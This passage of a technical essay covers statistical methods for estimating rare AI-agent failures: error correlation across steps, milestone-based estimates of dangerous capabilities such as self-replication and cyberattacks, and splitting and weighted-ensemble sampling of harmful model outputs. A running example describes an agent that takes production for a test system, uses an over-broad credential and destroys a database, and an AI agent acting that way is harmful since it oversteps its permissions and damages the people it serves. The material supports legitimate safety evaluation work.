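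Wang and colleagues also studied 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Half of the first errors came within the first 18% of the run, and the visible failure usually came much later. In 68 runs, evidence in the record, such as an earlier search result, contradicted the error before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of those runs. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but none of those responses fully removed the error.

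The sample excludes runs that recovered and succeeded, so it can't provide a recovery rate, although this result may look like one close to zero. The annotations are also less certain than human ones, because Claude, Anthropic's model, did all of them, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure its agreement with people who annotated the same fields. In the 88 runs for which people had separately marked a decisive mistake, Claude's starting point was within one step of it 59% of the time, although the two labels don't mean quite the same thing. The study is better evidence that agents overlook useful information than of how often they recover.

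### Errors that cause errors, and hard tasks

The jump from 3.0% to 40.4% in Rahman and colleagues' software runs doesn't show that mistakes cause further mistakes, because hard tasks can produce the same pattern, just as hard inputs make separately written programs fail together. Suppose 12% of runs have a 40% chance of a mistake at every step, independent of earlier steps, and the rest have no mistakes. If an evaluator pools the steps from all the runs, the error rate is still about 3% after a correct step and 40% after a mistake, because mistakes occur only in the hard runs.

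The real runs are surely less extreme than this, but both sources of dependence probably contribute. Wang and colleagues review evidence for both. In repeated runs of the Toolathlon benchmark, an agent that departed from the usual sequence of tool calls was 22.7 percentage points more likely to do so again on the next call, even after the researchers controlled for the model and the task. This suggests that something within the run contributes to the dependence. But methods that seem to predict which runs will fail often work mainly by recognizing hard tasks. When researchers compared runs of the same task, early predictions were little better than chance.

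If mistakes cause more mistakes, a company can stop the chain by having the agent check its beliefs against the environment. If hard tasks cause the mistakes, the company may do better to keep those tasks away from the agent.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed in 2025 that an agent's success rate has a half-life. He used data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models on tasks and measures each task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. If the hazard is constant per minute of human work, the success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, the half-life. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of less than a minute.

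One reply is that the hazard declines, so an agent that has got through the first part of a long task is less likely to fail in each remaining minute. For the same half-life, a declining hazard gives better odds of success than Ord's formula on tasks longer than the half-life and worse odds on shorter ones.

When runs vary in difficulty, the average hazard can decline even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of the runs have a hazard of 5% per step and the other half have 0.5%. The average starts at 2.75%. After 50 steps, most of the riskier runs have failed, and the average among the survivors is about 0.9%, although no run's hazard has changed. Varying difficulty can also hide a rising hazard within each run, so a constant average is weak evidence that each run's hazard is constant.

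METR's success rates can't separate these explanations, because they measure whole runs on tasks of different lengths. An evaluator would need step-by-step records of repeated runs on the same tasks. In the cleanup example, suppose the agent picks the wrong system in 5% of runs, skips confirmation in 5%, and does both in 0.5%. If the errors were independent, it would do both in 0.25%. The evaluator can pair different runs of the same task and count how often the agent picks the wrong system in the first run and skips confirmation in the second. One run can't cause a mistake in another, so if this happens in more than 0.25% of pairs, the excess comes from the tasks.

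If the figure for the pairs is 0.35%, differences between tasks account for 0.1 percentage points of the excess. The remaining 0.15 points come from something within the run. The first mistake may cause the second, or a single event may cause both, such as a search that happened to return an outdated document.

To settle that, the evaluator has to plant the first mistake, as Sinha and colleagues did. For an agent, the evaluator has to change both the environment and the history in randomly chosen runs of the same task. If the agent then skips confirmation more often than in the unchanged runs, the planted mistake must be the cause. But as with the false label on a production system, a planted mistake may not have the same effect as a natural one.

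### Any error and all errors

As with the caregiving robot's protective layers, errors that cluster make joint failures more common but also leave more runs with no errors. Both effects can be very large. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, with a 1% chance of a mistake at each, so that it averages one mistake per run whether or not the mistakes are correlated. If they are independent, 63% of runs contain at least one mistake. If they are perfectly correlated, the agent gets every step wrong in 1% of runs and makes no mistakes in the rest.

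Suppose a disaster requires mistakes at three particular steps. If the mistakes are independent, this happens in one run in a million, but if they are perfectly correlated, it happens in one in 100. The middle column of this table shows a less extreme case, in which a tenth of runs have a 10% error rate and the rest make no mistakes.

| Outcome in 100 steps | Independent errors | Errors only in a tenth of runs | Perfect correlation |
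|---|---|---|---|
| At least one mistake | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| Mistakes at three named steps | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| At least three mistakes anywhere | 8% | 10% | 1% |

The last row shows why an evaluator has to specify which mistakes a disaster needs. If any three mistakes are enough, moderate clustering makes the disaster slightly more common, but perfect correlation makes it rarer. The cleanup disaster needs particular mistakes, so the second row applies to it.

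Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, get the direction of the first row wrong. They argue that positive correlation makes long tasks fail more often than independent errors would. If ε is the error rate per step, T is the number of steps, and the covariance between errors at any two steps is ρε², they give this upper limit on the chance of a run with no mistakes:

exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2)

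In the perfectly correlated example, ε is 0.01, T is 100 and the covariance is 0.0099. The formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁻²², even though 99% of runs contain no mistakes.

Their derivation correctly starts from the fact that positive correlation increases the variance of the number of mistakes. But the average number stays the same, so some runs have more mistakes and others have fewer. This usually makes perfect runs more common. It always does if, when there have been no mistakes so far, the next step is never more likely to fail than it is on average. Khanal and colleagues also write that the chance of failure grows at least in proportion to ε × exp(ρT). That can't hold for long tasks, because the expression grows without limit and a probability can't exceed 1.

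Their experiment doesn't clearly support the claim either. They ran 10 open models on 396 tasks of four lengths and compared the results with a formula that assumes errors are independent. For Qwen3 30B, the formula predicted 33% success on long tasks, but the actual rate was 22%. When the same calculation is applied to all 10 models, however, 8 did better than predicted on long tasks, and 6 did worse than predicted on medium tasks. Where models did worse, the steps in longer tasks may be harder, or accuracy may decline as the context grows. Positive correlation between errors alone, with the same error rate at each step, would normally make success more likely than the formula predicts.

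Lin and colleagues correctly derive whether multiplying the steps' separate success rates overstates or understates the chance of a run without errors. They check the result on ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out tasks through text commands. For both models they tested, a step was more likely to succeed when all the earlier ones had. Multiplying the rates understated the chance of an error-free run at every length beyond a few steps.

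Rahman and colleagues' software-engineering figures show how large both effects can be. If the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the previous step was wrong, rates of 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a mistake imply that 4.8% of all steps are mistakes. Over 28 steps, the average length of their software runs, independent errors at 4.8% would put at least one mistake in 75% of runs, but the dependent rates give 58%. Three given steps in a row would all be wrong about 1 time in 9,000 if errors were independent, and about 1 time in 130 with the dependent rates. An evaluator who assumed independence would therefore overestimate how many runs contain a mistake and underestimate the chance of three mistakes in a row by a factor of about 70.

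## Estimating an agent's success on hard tasks from its milestones

To succeed at a hard task, an agent usually has to get every stage right, so evaluators can also estimate its overall success rate by multiplying the success rates of the stages. They care most about this estimate when the task is dangerous, such as setting up a copy of itself on a new server, and success is too rare to observe. On easier tasks, researchers can check the method by counting successes in full runs.

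In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this approach to test the company's Gemini 1.0 models. They first ran each task from start to finish. If the agent never succeeded, they divided the task into milestones to pass in order. Setting up a Bitcoin wallet, for example, means downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address. They then started the agent at each milestone, with a person's solution to the earlier ones already in place. The share of runs that reach the next milestone estimates the conditional probability of reaching it, and by the chain rule the product of these probabilities estimates the success rate for the whole task.

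Estimating the pass rate of each stage separately and multiplying the results takes far fewer runs than plain sampling. Suppose a task has three stages and the agent passes each 1 time in 10, so it completes the task 1 time in 1,000. In 100 full runs, it has a 90% chance of never succeeding. Running each stage 100 times takes about as much compute, because each run covers only part of the task, and gives an estimate with a relative error of about 54%. Plain sampling would need about 3,400 full runs to match that.

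The method gives an upper bound even if the agent fails every run at every milestone. On the task "Implement paper", two Gemini models failed all ten unaided runs at each of four milestones. Phuong's team assumed beforehand that every success rate was equally likely, and calculated a 97.5% upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 for success on the whole task. Forty failed full runs would have put the rate below only about 1 in 11 at the same confidence. The milestone bound is tighter because the method multiplies the success rates at the four milestones.

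### Choosing the agent's next step for it

When an agent couldn't pass a milestone, Phuong's team used a method called expert best-of-N. The agent generates N possible next steps, and software sorts them from most to least probable under the model. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. The agent continues from there, and the process repeats until the agent finishes or runs out of steps.

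If the expert picks the option in position i, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first option, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The factor is smaller for later options because the expert gives the agent more information by choosing a less likely option. The factors add up to 1 over all possible positions.

The expert method resembles importance sampling, with the expert-guided agent as the proposal. But importance sampling weights each outcome by its probability under the original system divided by its probability under the altered one, while the expert method uses a fixed formula. If 9 in 10 of the agent's options would make progress, the right factor for that step is about 0.9, but the formula never gives more than 0.5. For ten easy steps in a row, the formula would give at most 1 in 1,024, even for an agent that always succeeds.

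The formula can also overestimate the agent's chance of success. With 16 options per step, the smallest possible factor is 1/272. If the agent finds the right step only 1 time in 1,000, the expert will usually see no good option, but when one does appear, the factor will be too high.

### Checking both methods against full runs

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested both methods on ten tasks with two to eight milestones each. They ran each task from start to finish 100 times and each milestone 100 times. They scored the full runs in two ways, first by whether the final answer was right, and then by whether the agent had also submitted the right answer at every milestone in order.

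| Task | Model | Right final answer | Every milestone right too | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and run a script | GPT-3.5 | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Marathon pace | GPT-3.5 | 25% | 20% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Fibonacci number | GPT-4o | 29% | 27% | 24.8% | 1.7% |
| Debug a program | GPT-3.5 | 40% | 30% | 36.4% | 5.0% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | GPT-4o | 48% | 38% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
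| Collatz sequence | GPT-4o | 76% | 72% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
| Scavenger hunt | GPT-4o | 79% | 46% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Freon volume | GPT-4o | 91% | 58% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Food sales | GPT-4o | 95% | 73% | 76.9% | 5.5% |
| Repeated doubling | GPT-3.5 | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |

When success required every milestone, the milestone estimates were close, and only the script task fell outside its 97.5% interval. When only the final answer mattered, all ten estimates were too low, and seven of the observed rates were above their intervals. Two of those seven, marathon pace and the Collatz sequence, missed by less than two percentage points, which is within the sampling error of 100 full runs, but the underestimation across all ten tasks is still convincing.

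The expert estimates were much worse. They were lower for the doubling task, which the agent nearly always solved, than for the script task, which it almost never solved. The doubling task has eight milestones, and eight first choices in a row, each counted as 1/2, give 1/256, or 0.4%, the same as the reported estimate. The researchers also tried multiplying together the share of options at each step that would make progress. This was better but still unreliable, giving 98% for the doubling task but only 24% for freon volume.

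Højmark and colleagues proved that the milestone method never has higher variance than the same number of full runs, provided the task really does require every milestone. They also found less variance in the expert method. But both methods' estimates were too low here, and underestimating is the more dangerous error when the task is something an agent shouldn't be able to do.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are far weaker than today's agents, so these success rates are now mostly of historical interest. Most of the tasks were also too easy to test the methods on rare successes. Only the script task had a success rate below 20%, and its milestone estimate was 30 times too low when only the final answer counted.

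### A second route to the answer

The milestone estimates are low mainly because agents can succeed without following the planned route. In one task, the evaluators expected a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour.

Suppose an agent has to get some server software running. The evaluator expects it to fix an error in the source code and then configure the program. In 1,000 full runs, the agent fixes the error 100 times and finishes the task in 20 of those runs. In another 60 runs, it gives up on the source code and downloads a ready-made copy, and 30 of those runs succeed. The true success rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

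The milestone method counts the 60 downloads as failures at the first stage, and it multiplies 10% by 20% to get 2%. As with a path missing from a fault tree, testing the listed stages more wouldn't correct this error.

The evaluator could change the first milestone to "has a working copy of the software", which the agent passes in 160 runs. But if every second-stage test starts from a copy that a person built from source, the agent still finishes only 20% of the time, and the estimate is 3.2%. To get 5%, the evaluator has to start the tests from a random sample of the 160 copies that the agent obtained itself, 50 of which lead to success. Splitting uses this kind of restart.

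### Prepared starting states

A prepared state can also make the estimate too high. Suppose a person's tidy build lets the agent finish 60% of the time instead of 20%. The milestone estimate becomes 6%, which is above the true rate even though it still leaves out the downloads.

Something like this may have happened in the script task, where only 7 of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions, and the agent then almost never passed the second. When Højmark's team restarted the second stage from a human-written solution, the overall estimate rose about 40-fold, from 0.1% to 4.3%. The observed rate for passing every milestone was 1%, but that was one success in 100 runs, which is too little evidence to tell which estimate was closer. The team usually started each stage from the agent's own successful attempts at the previous one, so prepared states don't explain the general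 shortfall in the table.

A prepared state might be easier for several reasons. Its history contains no mistakes, and in the running-sum test, mistakes in the history made ordinary models less accurate. The agent may also start each stage with a full allowance of time and text, when a real run might have used most of that allowance by then. And in a real run, an agent can pass a milestone but leave a problem that the milestone's check doesn't detect.

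Starting an agent from a prepared state can make the estimate too low if that state lacks something useful the agent would have carried over from earlier stages. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which one hidden factor determines whether the agent passes every stage. Suppose that in 1 run in 100 the agent thinks of an approach that solves both stages of a task, and otherwise fails both. Testing each stage separately from a prepared state gives a success rate of 1 in 100 per stage, and multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000 for the task. The true rate is 1 in 100, because any agent that has passed the first stage already has the approach it needs for the second.

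### What the agent keeps after a failure

Stage tests usually give the agent one try, but agents in use often retry. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the "Implement paper" record of 40 failures to calculate how many tries an agent could have before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, counting each attempt at a single milestone as one try. At 97.5% confidence, the limit is 185 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed.

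The difference comes from how the chances accumulate. With k milestones, a small pass rate p for each and B tries, the chance of completing the task is roughly

- Bpᵏ if a failure erases all progress
- (Bp)ᵏ/k! if the agent keeps its progress, as long as Bp is small.

If the agent is equally likely to pass each milestone, the highest pass rate still plausible after the 40 failures is 8.8%. At that rate, the agent has about a 0.5% chance of completing four milestones in 100 tries if each failure erases its progress, and a 98% chance if it keeps its progress. An agent working on a computer often keeps the files and accounts it has created, so the second case may be closer to real use.

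Both calculations assume that, whatever has happened before, the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than in the tests from prepared states. They also assume that it can't skip a milestone or find another route. The 40 failures provide no evidence for either assumption.

### How evaluators score partial progress now

Some evaluators now report partial progress without using it to estimate the probability of success. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. The agent starts every run from the beginning. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026 and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and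 never finished.

You can't tell much about how often an agent finishes from the average number of steps it completes. The average is 22 if every run stops after 22 steps, but also if 69% of runs finish and the rest fail immediately. If the steps came in order and were all independent and equally hard, averages of 22 and 16 would imply completion rates of about 46% and 22%. The observed rates were 30% and zero, which might mean that a few late steps are much harder than the others, though 20 runs aren't enough to be sure.

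Full runs have the opposite weakness, because a run that fails early gives no evidence about the agent's ability at later stages. Mythos Preview failed AISI's second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model finished that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) found a similar problem in tests of security agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing things it had obtained earlier in a task, but mostly it had failed to obtain them in the first place. The paper recommends reporting both the overall success rate and the success rate among runs that reached the relevant point.

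The amount of text a model is allowed to process also affects the results. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models between ten and a thousand times the usual allowance and found large gains on several benchmarks, including cybersecurity ones. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large allowances. If a tight limit halves the measured success rate at each of four stages, the product of the four rates will be 16 times too low.

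Other tests don't set a route, so evaluators have no list of milestones whose success rates they can multiply. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results separately for tests of single skills, complete attack scenarios, and attacks on real products with no planted weakness. AISI's hardest simulation, Zero Energy, also has no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run by finding their own attack paths.

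Zero Energy also contained an accidental shortcut. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. An evaluator who had made breaking into those machines a milestone would have multiplied by the success rate for a stage the models could skip. Stronger agents are probably better at finding such routes, so the bias Højmark's team measured may be larger now.

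### Stage results and later success

*Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write code to reconstruct scientific images, allows a rough comparison between stage results and success on the whole task. It scored whether Claude Opus 4.6 had the right plan, whether it wrote the individual functions correctly and whether it solved each task from start to finish. The published rates imply the following results for 57 tasks.

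| Stage results | Tasks | Solved from start to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and functions both right | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| Only the plan right | 22 | 8 (36%) |
| Only the functions right | 6 | 1 (17%) |
| Both wrong | 22 | 3 (14%) |

The plan was right on 51% of tasks and the functions were right on 23%. Multiplying these gives 12%, which matches how often both were right, so independence was a good assumption here. But the agent solved 30% of tasks, because it could succeed without getting both stages right. At least one stage was wrong in 12 of its 17 successes.

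Stage rates are easier to trust when the task has a fixed sequence of steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used a puzzle in which the solver moves disks one at a time. Every agent followed the same strategy, so the researchers knew the correct position before each move and could measure the error rate on a random sample of moves. They used this rate to estimate the system's chance of success before the full run, which it completed without an error.

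A prepared position in this puzzle is the same as one the system reaches by playing correctly, and the prescribed strategy allows only one route. Few tasks outside puzzles have both properties. Even here, one perfect run can't show whether the forecast was accurate, because a system with a 60% chance of success would usually have finished too.

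## Staged sampling of rare harmful stories from a language model

Starting an agent from a prepared milestone can make the estimate too high or too low, because the agent might have arrived there in a different state on its own. Splitting avoids this by using only states the agent has reached by itself. When a run moves towards the failure, the evaluator copies it and continues each copy separately. The copies get smaller weights, so that together they count for no more than the original did.

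Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim introduced one form of splitting, Weighted Ensemble, in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use it in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* to estimate how often a small language model writes a toxic story. A story is a convenient stand-in for an agent's run because it also unfolds step by step, but an evaluator can save a half-written story with almost no effort and generate a million complete ones to check the estimate.

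### Copying and merging partial stories

The evaluator starts with N copies of the prompt, each with a weight of 1/N. The model extends each copy as it normally would until it reaches a checkpoint, set after a fixed number of words or word fragments. The evaluator then sorts the partial stories into groups, ideally so that stories in the same group are about equally likely to end badly. Each group gets roughly the same number of places.

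The evaluator fills each group's places by drawing stories from that group at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights. A story can be drawn several times or not at all. Each place receives an equal share of the group's total weight. The model then continues each drawn story to the next checkpoint, and the process repeats until the stories are complete. The estimate is the total weight of the toxic stories.

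For example, suppose there are eight partial stories with a weight of 1/8 each. Seven seem ordinary and one has turned menacing. If each group gets four places, the menacing story is copied four times, with a weight of 1/32 per copy. The seven ordinary stories are reduced to four, with a weight of 7/32 each, so the weights still add up to 1. If one menacing copy is the only story that ends up toxic, the estimate is 1/32. Plain sampling with eight stories can only give multiples of 1/8.

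### Why the grouping doesn't bias the estimate

A partial story's risk is the probability that it will end up toxic. The total is the sum of each story's weight times its risk. At the start, every story is just the prompt, so every risk, and therefore the total, equals the rate that the evaluator wants to know. At the end, each story's risk is 1 if it is toxic and 0 if it isn't, so the total is the estimate. The estimate is therefore unbiased if the total stays the same on average at every step.

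A story's risk of ending up harmful stays the same on average as the model writes more text, because the current risk is the average of the risks the story could have at the next checkpoint. For instance, a story with a 1% risk might have a 1 in 10 chance of rising to 10% and otherwise fall to 0%.

Copying also keeps it the same. Suppose a story has weight w, and its group has total weight W and n places. The story fills each place with probability w/W, and each copy weighs W/n, so the expected total weight of its copies is

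n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w

The size of the group and the number of places cancel out, so the estimate is unbiased even if the evaluator groups the stories at random or changes the grouping halfway through. The only condition is that the evaluator chooses groups and places based on what has happened so far, without looking at how the stories end.

### Why the grouping still matters

An unbiased method is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. For example, a method that returns zero nine times out of ten and ten times the true rate otherwise is unbiased but nearly useless.

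Liu and colleagues show that copying within a group adds W²V/n to the variance of the estimate, where V is the variance of the risks within the group. It doesn't matter which stories the evaluator keeps if they all have the same risk, but if one dangerous story is grouped with many harmless ones, the estimate depends heavily on whether the evaluator keeps it.

Suppose that, halfway through, 1% of stories have a 1 in 100 chance of ending up toxic and the rest have none, so the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 stories, plain sampling would find 0.1 toxic ones on average, with a relative error of about 316%. If the evaluator puts the ten or so dangerous stories in one group and continues 500 copies from that group, about five of the copies will end up toxic, each with a weight of 1/50,000. The relative error falls to about 56%. Plain sampling would need more than 30,000 stories to match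 that.

If the evaluator instead picks ten stories at random for the small group, the other 990 have to share 500 places, and the relative error rises to about 440%, worse than plain sampling. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that when groups get equal numbers of places, dividing one group into two unequal ones increases the variance unless it separates stories with different risks. Doubling the number of groups reduces the variance only if it more than halves the variation within groups, weighted by the square of each group's probability.

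### The toxic-story test

Liu and colleagues first grouped stories with similar activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text. At the eighth checkpoint they switched to grouping by the harm score, the same toxicity rating that determines whether a finished story counts as harmful. They didn't use the harm score throughout because it measures how toxic the text already is, and the opening of a story that will turn toxic may look like any other. The activations may carry earlier signs of where a story is going.

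Liu and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. In one prompt, a girl finds a huge old cabinet in the living room and tries to open it. Plain sampling produced 1,048,576 stories, of which 1.24 in 100,000 were toxic, and this is the reference rate. Each Weighted Ensemble estimate used 14,336 stories, and they repeated each method 40 times. The last row of the table, for plain sampling with the same number of stories, is calculated from the reference rate.

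| Grouping | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation of single estimates, per 100,000 | Efficiency compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 activations, then harm score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| Layer 3 and final-layer activations, then harm score | 1.25 | 2.07 | 2.02 |
| Layer 3 activations, then harm score | 1.19 | 2.93 | 1.01 |
| Harm score throughout | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
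| Random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
| None (plain sampling) | 1.24 | 2.94 | 1 |

The averages for the three groupings that used activations came within 5% of the reference rate, while the average for the harm score alone was 50% above it. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the reference rate comes from only about 13 toxic stories. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000, which includes the harm score's 1.86. Even the best grouping's average over 40 runs has a standard error of about 25% of the rate, so coming within 1% or 4% of the reference was partly luck. Every grouping gives an unbiased estimate, so with enough runs all these averages would converge on the same number.

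The standard deviations are more useful for comparing the groupings, although a few large estimates can dominate them. With the best grouping, single estimates had a standard deviation of 2.00 per 100,000, about 1.6 times the rate, so one run would give little more than the rough order of magnitude. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 3.7 million stories with this grouping, compared with about 8 million with plain sampling.

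The share of toxic stories in the final sample is a poor measure of how well the method works. When the method used the harm score alone, 97% of the final stories were toxic, but it was less than half as efficient as plain sampling. Many of those stories were probably near-copies that shared most of their text, which would provide little information about how often such stories arise.

Liu and colleagues ran a second test on Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model, using prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The failure rates were 2.6% for disinformation, 3.8% for hate and harassment, and 0.25% for illegal goods. Weighted Ensemble with activations gave estimates within 14%, 16% and 26% of these rates, respectively. Judging by the reported spread over five runs, it was no better than plain sampling for the two more common failures but perhaps five times as efficient for the rarest. Five runs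 are too few to establish this, but it would make sense, since plain sampling already works well when failures are common.

### Changing the definition of harm afterwards

Evaluators sometimes decide after a test that they should have counted more outcomes as failures. Liu and colleagues tried this with a story about a rhinoceros in a forest. They generated stories while looking for a toxicity score of at least 5, then lowered the threshold to 3 without generating more. The lower threshold raised the failure rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000, as estimated by plain sampling.

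The three versions of Weighted Ensemble that used activations were within about 2% of the new rate, and the version that used only the harm score was 14% too high. Two methods that draw samples from an altered model gave about 12 in 100,000, less than half the true rate, although both had been within 8% under the original definition. An altered model tuned to produce the original kind of harm may rarely produce the kinds that the new definition adds. Weighted Ensemble takes all its text from the original model, and its weights don't depend on the final definition, so the evaluator can recount the same samples under the new definition.

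Likewise, a company that had searched its agent's runs for deleted databases could go back through the saved runs and also count overwritten ones. But lowering a threshold is an easy case, because a story on its way to a score of 5 often resembles one that will reach 3. If the new definition covers something that the grouping ignored, the estimate will still be unbiased, but its error could be larger than that of plain sampling.

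### Letting the samples set the stages

Evaluators often don't know in advance where to put the stages. Adaptive multilevel splitting uses the samples to place them. The evaluator scores every sample by how close it is to the failure, and might set the first level at the score that half of the samples reach. The evaluator then discards the samples below that level and replaces them with copies of the others. After randomly varying the copies, the evaluator sets the next level in the same way. The estimated failure rate is the product of the shares of samples that passed each level. If half pass each time, ten levels correspond to a rate of about 1 in 1,000, and thirty to about 1 in a billion.

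*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this to a model's activations. Parulekar and Liu feed a small model random text and ask how often one particular token, a word or word fragment, is its top prediction for what comes next. The rates are between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. A sample's score is the margin by which the target token leads or trails the highest-ranked other token.

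Unlike a story, an activation cannot be continued, so its copies must be made to differ in another way. Parulekar and Liu make small random changes to each copy and reject any change that takes it back below the current level. To keep the copies realistic, they also use a formula for how common each activation is, fitted to activations from real inputs. The method is therefore unbiased only for the fitted distribution, and even then only in an idealised form. Some of the activations it finds may not correspond to any possible text.

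They compare it with quadratic logit decomposition, an estimator that Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton introduced in 2025. This method splits each activation into a part that points towards the target token and a part that contains everything else. It then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another, so 1,000 inputs give a million artificial activations. Counting how many of these produce the target token gives an estimate for events far too rare to appear among the original 1,000.

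Combining the parts freely is valid only if they are independent. The estimator first transforms the activations to make the parts uncorrelated, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. For example, if X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then X and X² are uncorrelated, even though X determines X². Parulekar and Liu found that the estimator tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. In the cleanup example, assuming independence leads to an underestimate, so an evaluator who doesn't know the direction of the dependence can't treat the result as a lower or upper bound.

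Parulekar and Liu's own method still has this problem to some extent. Their fitted formula treats the coordinates of the transformed activations as independent, and they attribute some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the formula's tails. They argue that their assumption is at least explicit and that someone could replace it with a better one.

### Choosing a score by the cost of underestimating

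Which of the two methods is better depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Parulekar and Liu propose a scoring rule with a parameter, α, that adjusts how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. An estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high at α = 1.5, and almost five times the penalty at α = 2. The rule also gives a finite penalty to an estimate of zero, which some earlier rules couldn't score at all.

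With the symmetric setting, adaptive splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the older estimator on the two-layer model. At α = 2, the older estimator did better because it tends to overestimate, so it avoided the larger penalty for underestimating. Parulekar and Liu conclude that evaluators should choose a method according to how harmful each kind of error would be to them. If the failure is losing a customer database, underestimating its probability is clearly worse than overestimating it.

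Relying on a biased method as a safety margin would still be risky. The overestimation came from how activations happened to behave in three small models, and in a larger model it could change in size or even become an underestimation. An evaluator can instead report the best estimate and an upper limit, and let the company base its decision on the limit.

The experiments also involved only single tokens and random inputs, not failures that develop over many steps. For the rarest tokens, the reference rates came from about four occurrences in 4.3 billion samples, so some of the measured error is noise in those rates.

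### Splitting the cleanup example

An agent's errors come in an order, which makes splitting a natural fit. Suppose the agent mistakes production for a test system in 5% of runs. In 20% of those, it finds and uses an over-broad credential. In 30% of the runs that remain, it skips the confirmation, and in 30% of the runs still left after that, the backups are unusable. By the chain rule, the disaster rate is

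0.05 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0009

This is 900 in a million, which is 180 times higher than the 5 in a million from multiplying the plain rates. The wrong-system rate is the same in both calculations, so the whole difference comes from the other three errors being more common once something has gone wrong.

To estimate this by splitting, the evaluator starts 1,000 runs and expects about 50 to end up on the wrong system. Copying each of these 20 times gives 1,000 runs again, and about 200 of them use the over-broad credential. The evaluator copies each of those five times to get back to 1,000, and about 300 skip the confirmation. The evaluator then copies runs from those 300 until there are 1,000 again, and the backups are unusable in about 300 of them. Each of these last 300 runs has a weight of 3 in a million, so the estimate is 900 in a million.

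The numbers of copies are chosen to keep the total number of runs steady. *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026) attributes this advice to a 1999 analysis by Glasserman and colleagues. If there are too few copies, the runs die out before reaching the failure, and if there are too many, the computation multiplies at every stage.

If the results at each stage are independent, which is the ideal case, the squared relative error is the sum of (1 − p)/(np) over the stages, where p is the share of runs that pass and n is the number of runs at that stage. With 1,000 runs per stage, the relative error is about 17%. Plain sampling would need about 40,000 complete runs to match this. Splitting uses 4,000 partial runs, which reduces the computation at least tenfold. More than two thirds of the variance comes from the first stage, where only 50 runs pass. Moving some runs from later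 stages to the first would reduce the error to about 15%.

The real error could be much larger than 17%, because copies of the same run share its early steps. Suppose only a tenth of the wrong-system runs could lead to the disaster, perhaps because in the others the agent has doubts that make it ask for confirmation. The first 1,000 runs would then contain about five dangerous ones, and a count of five has a relative error of about 45%. Making more copies of those five runs can't reduce that error. The formula would still give 17%, so the evaluator should repeat the whole procedure several times from the beginning and see how much the estimates vary.

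Weighted Ensemble keeps some runs that seem to be making no progress, with large weights. If an agent can destroy the data by a route that the evaluator didn't think of, those runs can still take it, and the estimate will include it. The milestone method misses such routes altogether because it requires every run to pass set stages. If the route is rare, the Weighted Ensemble estimate will still be noisy, because a single run with a large weight may account for most of it.

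### What an agent evaluation would need

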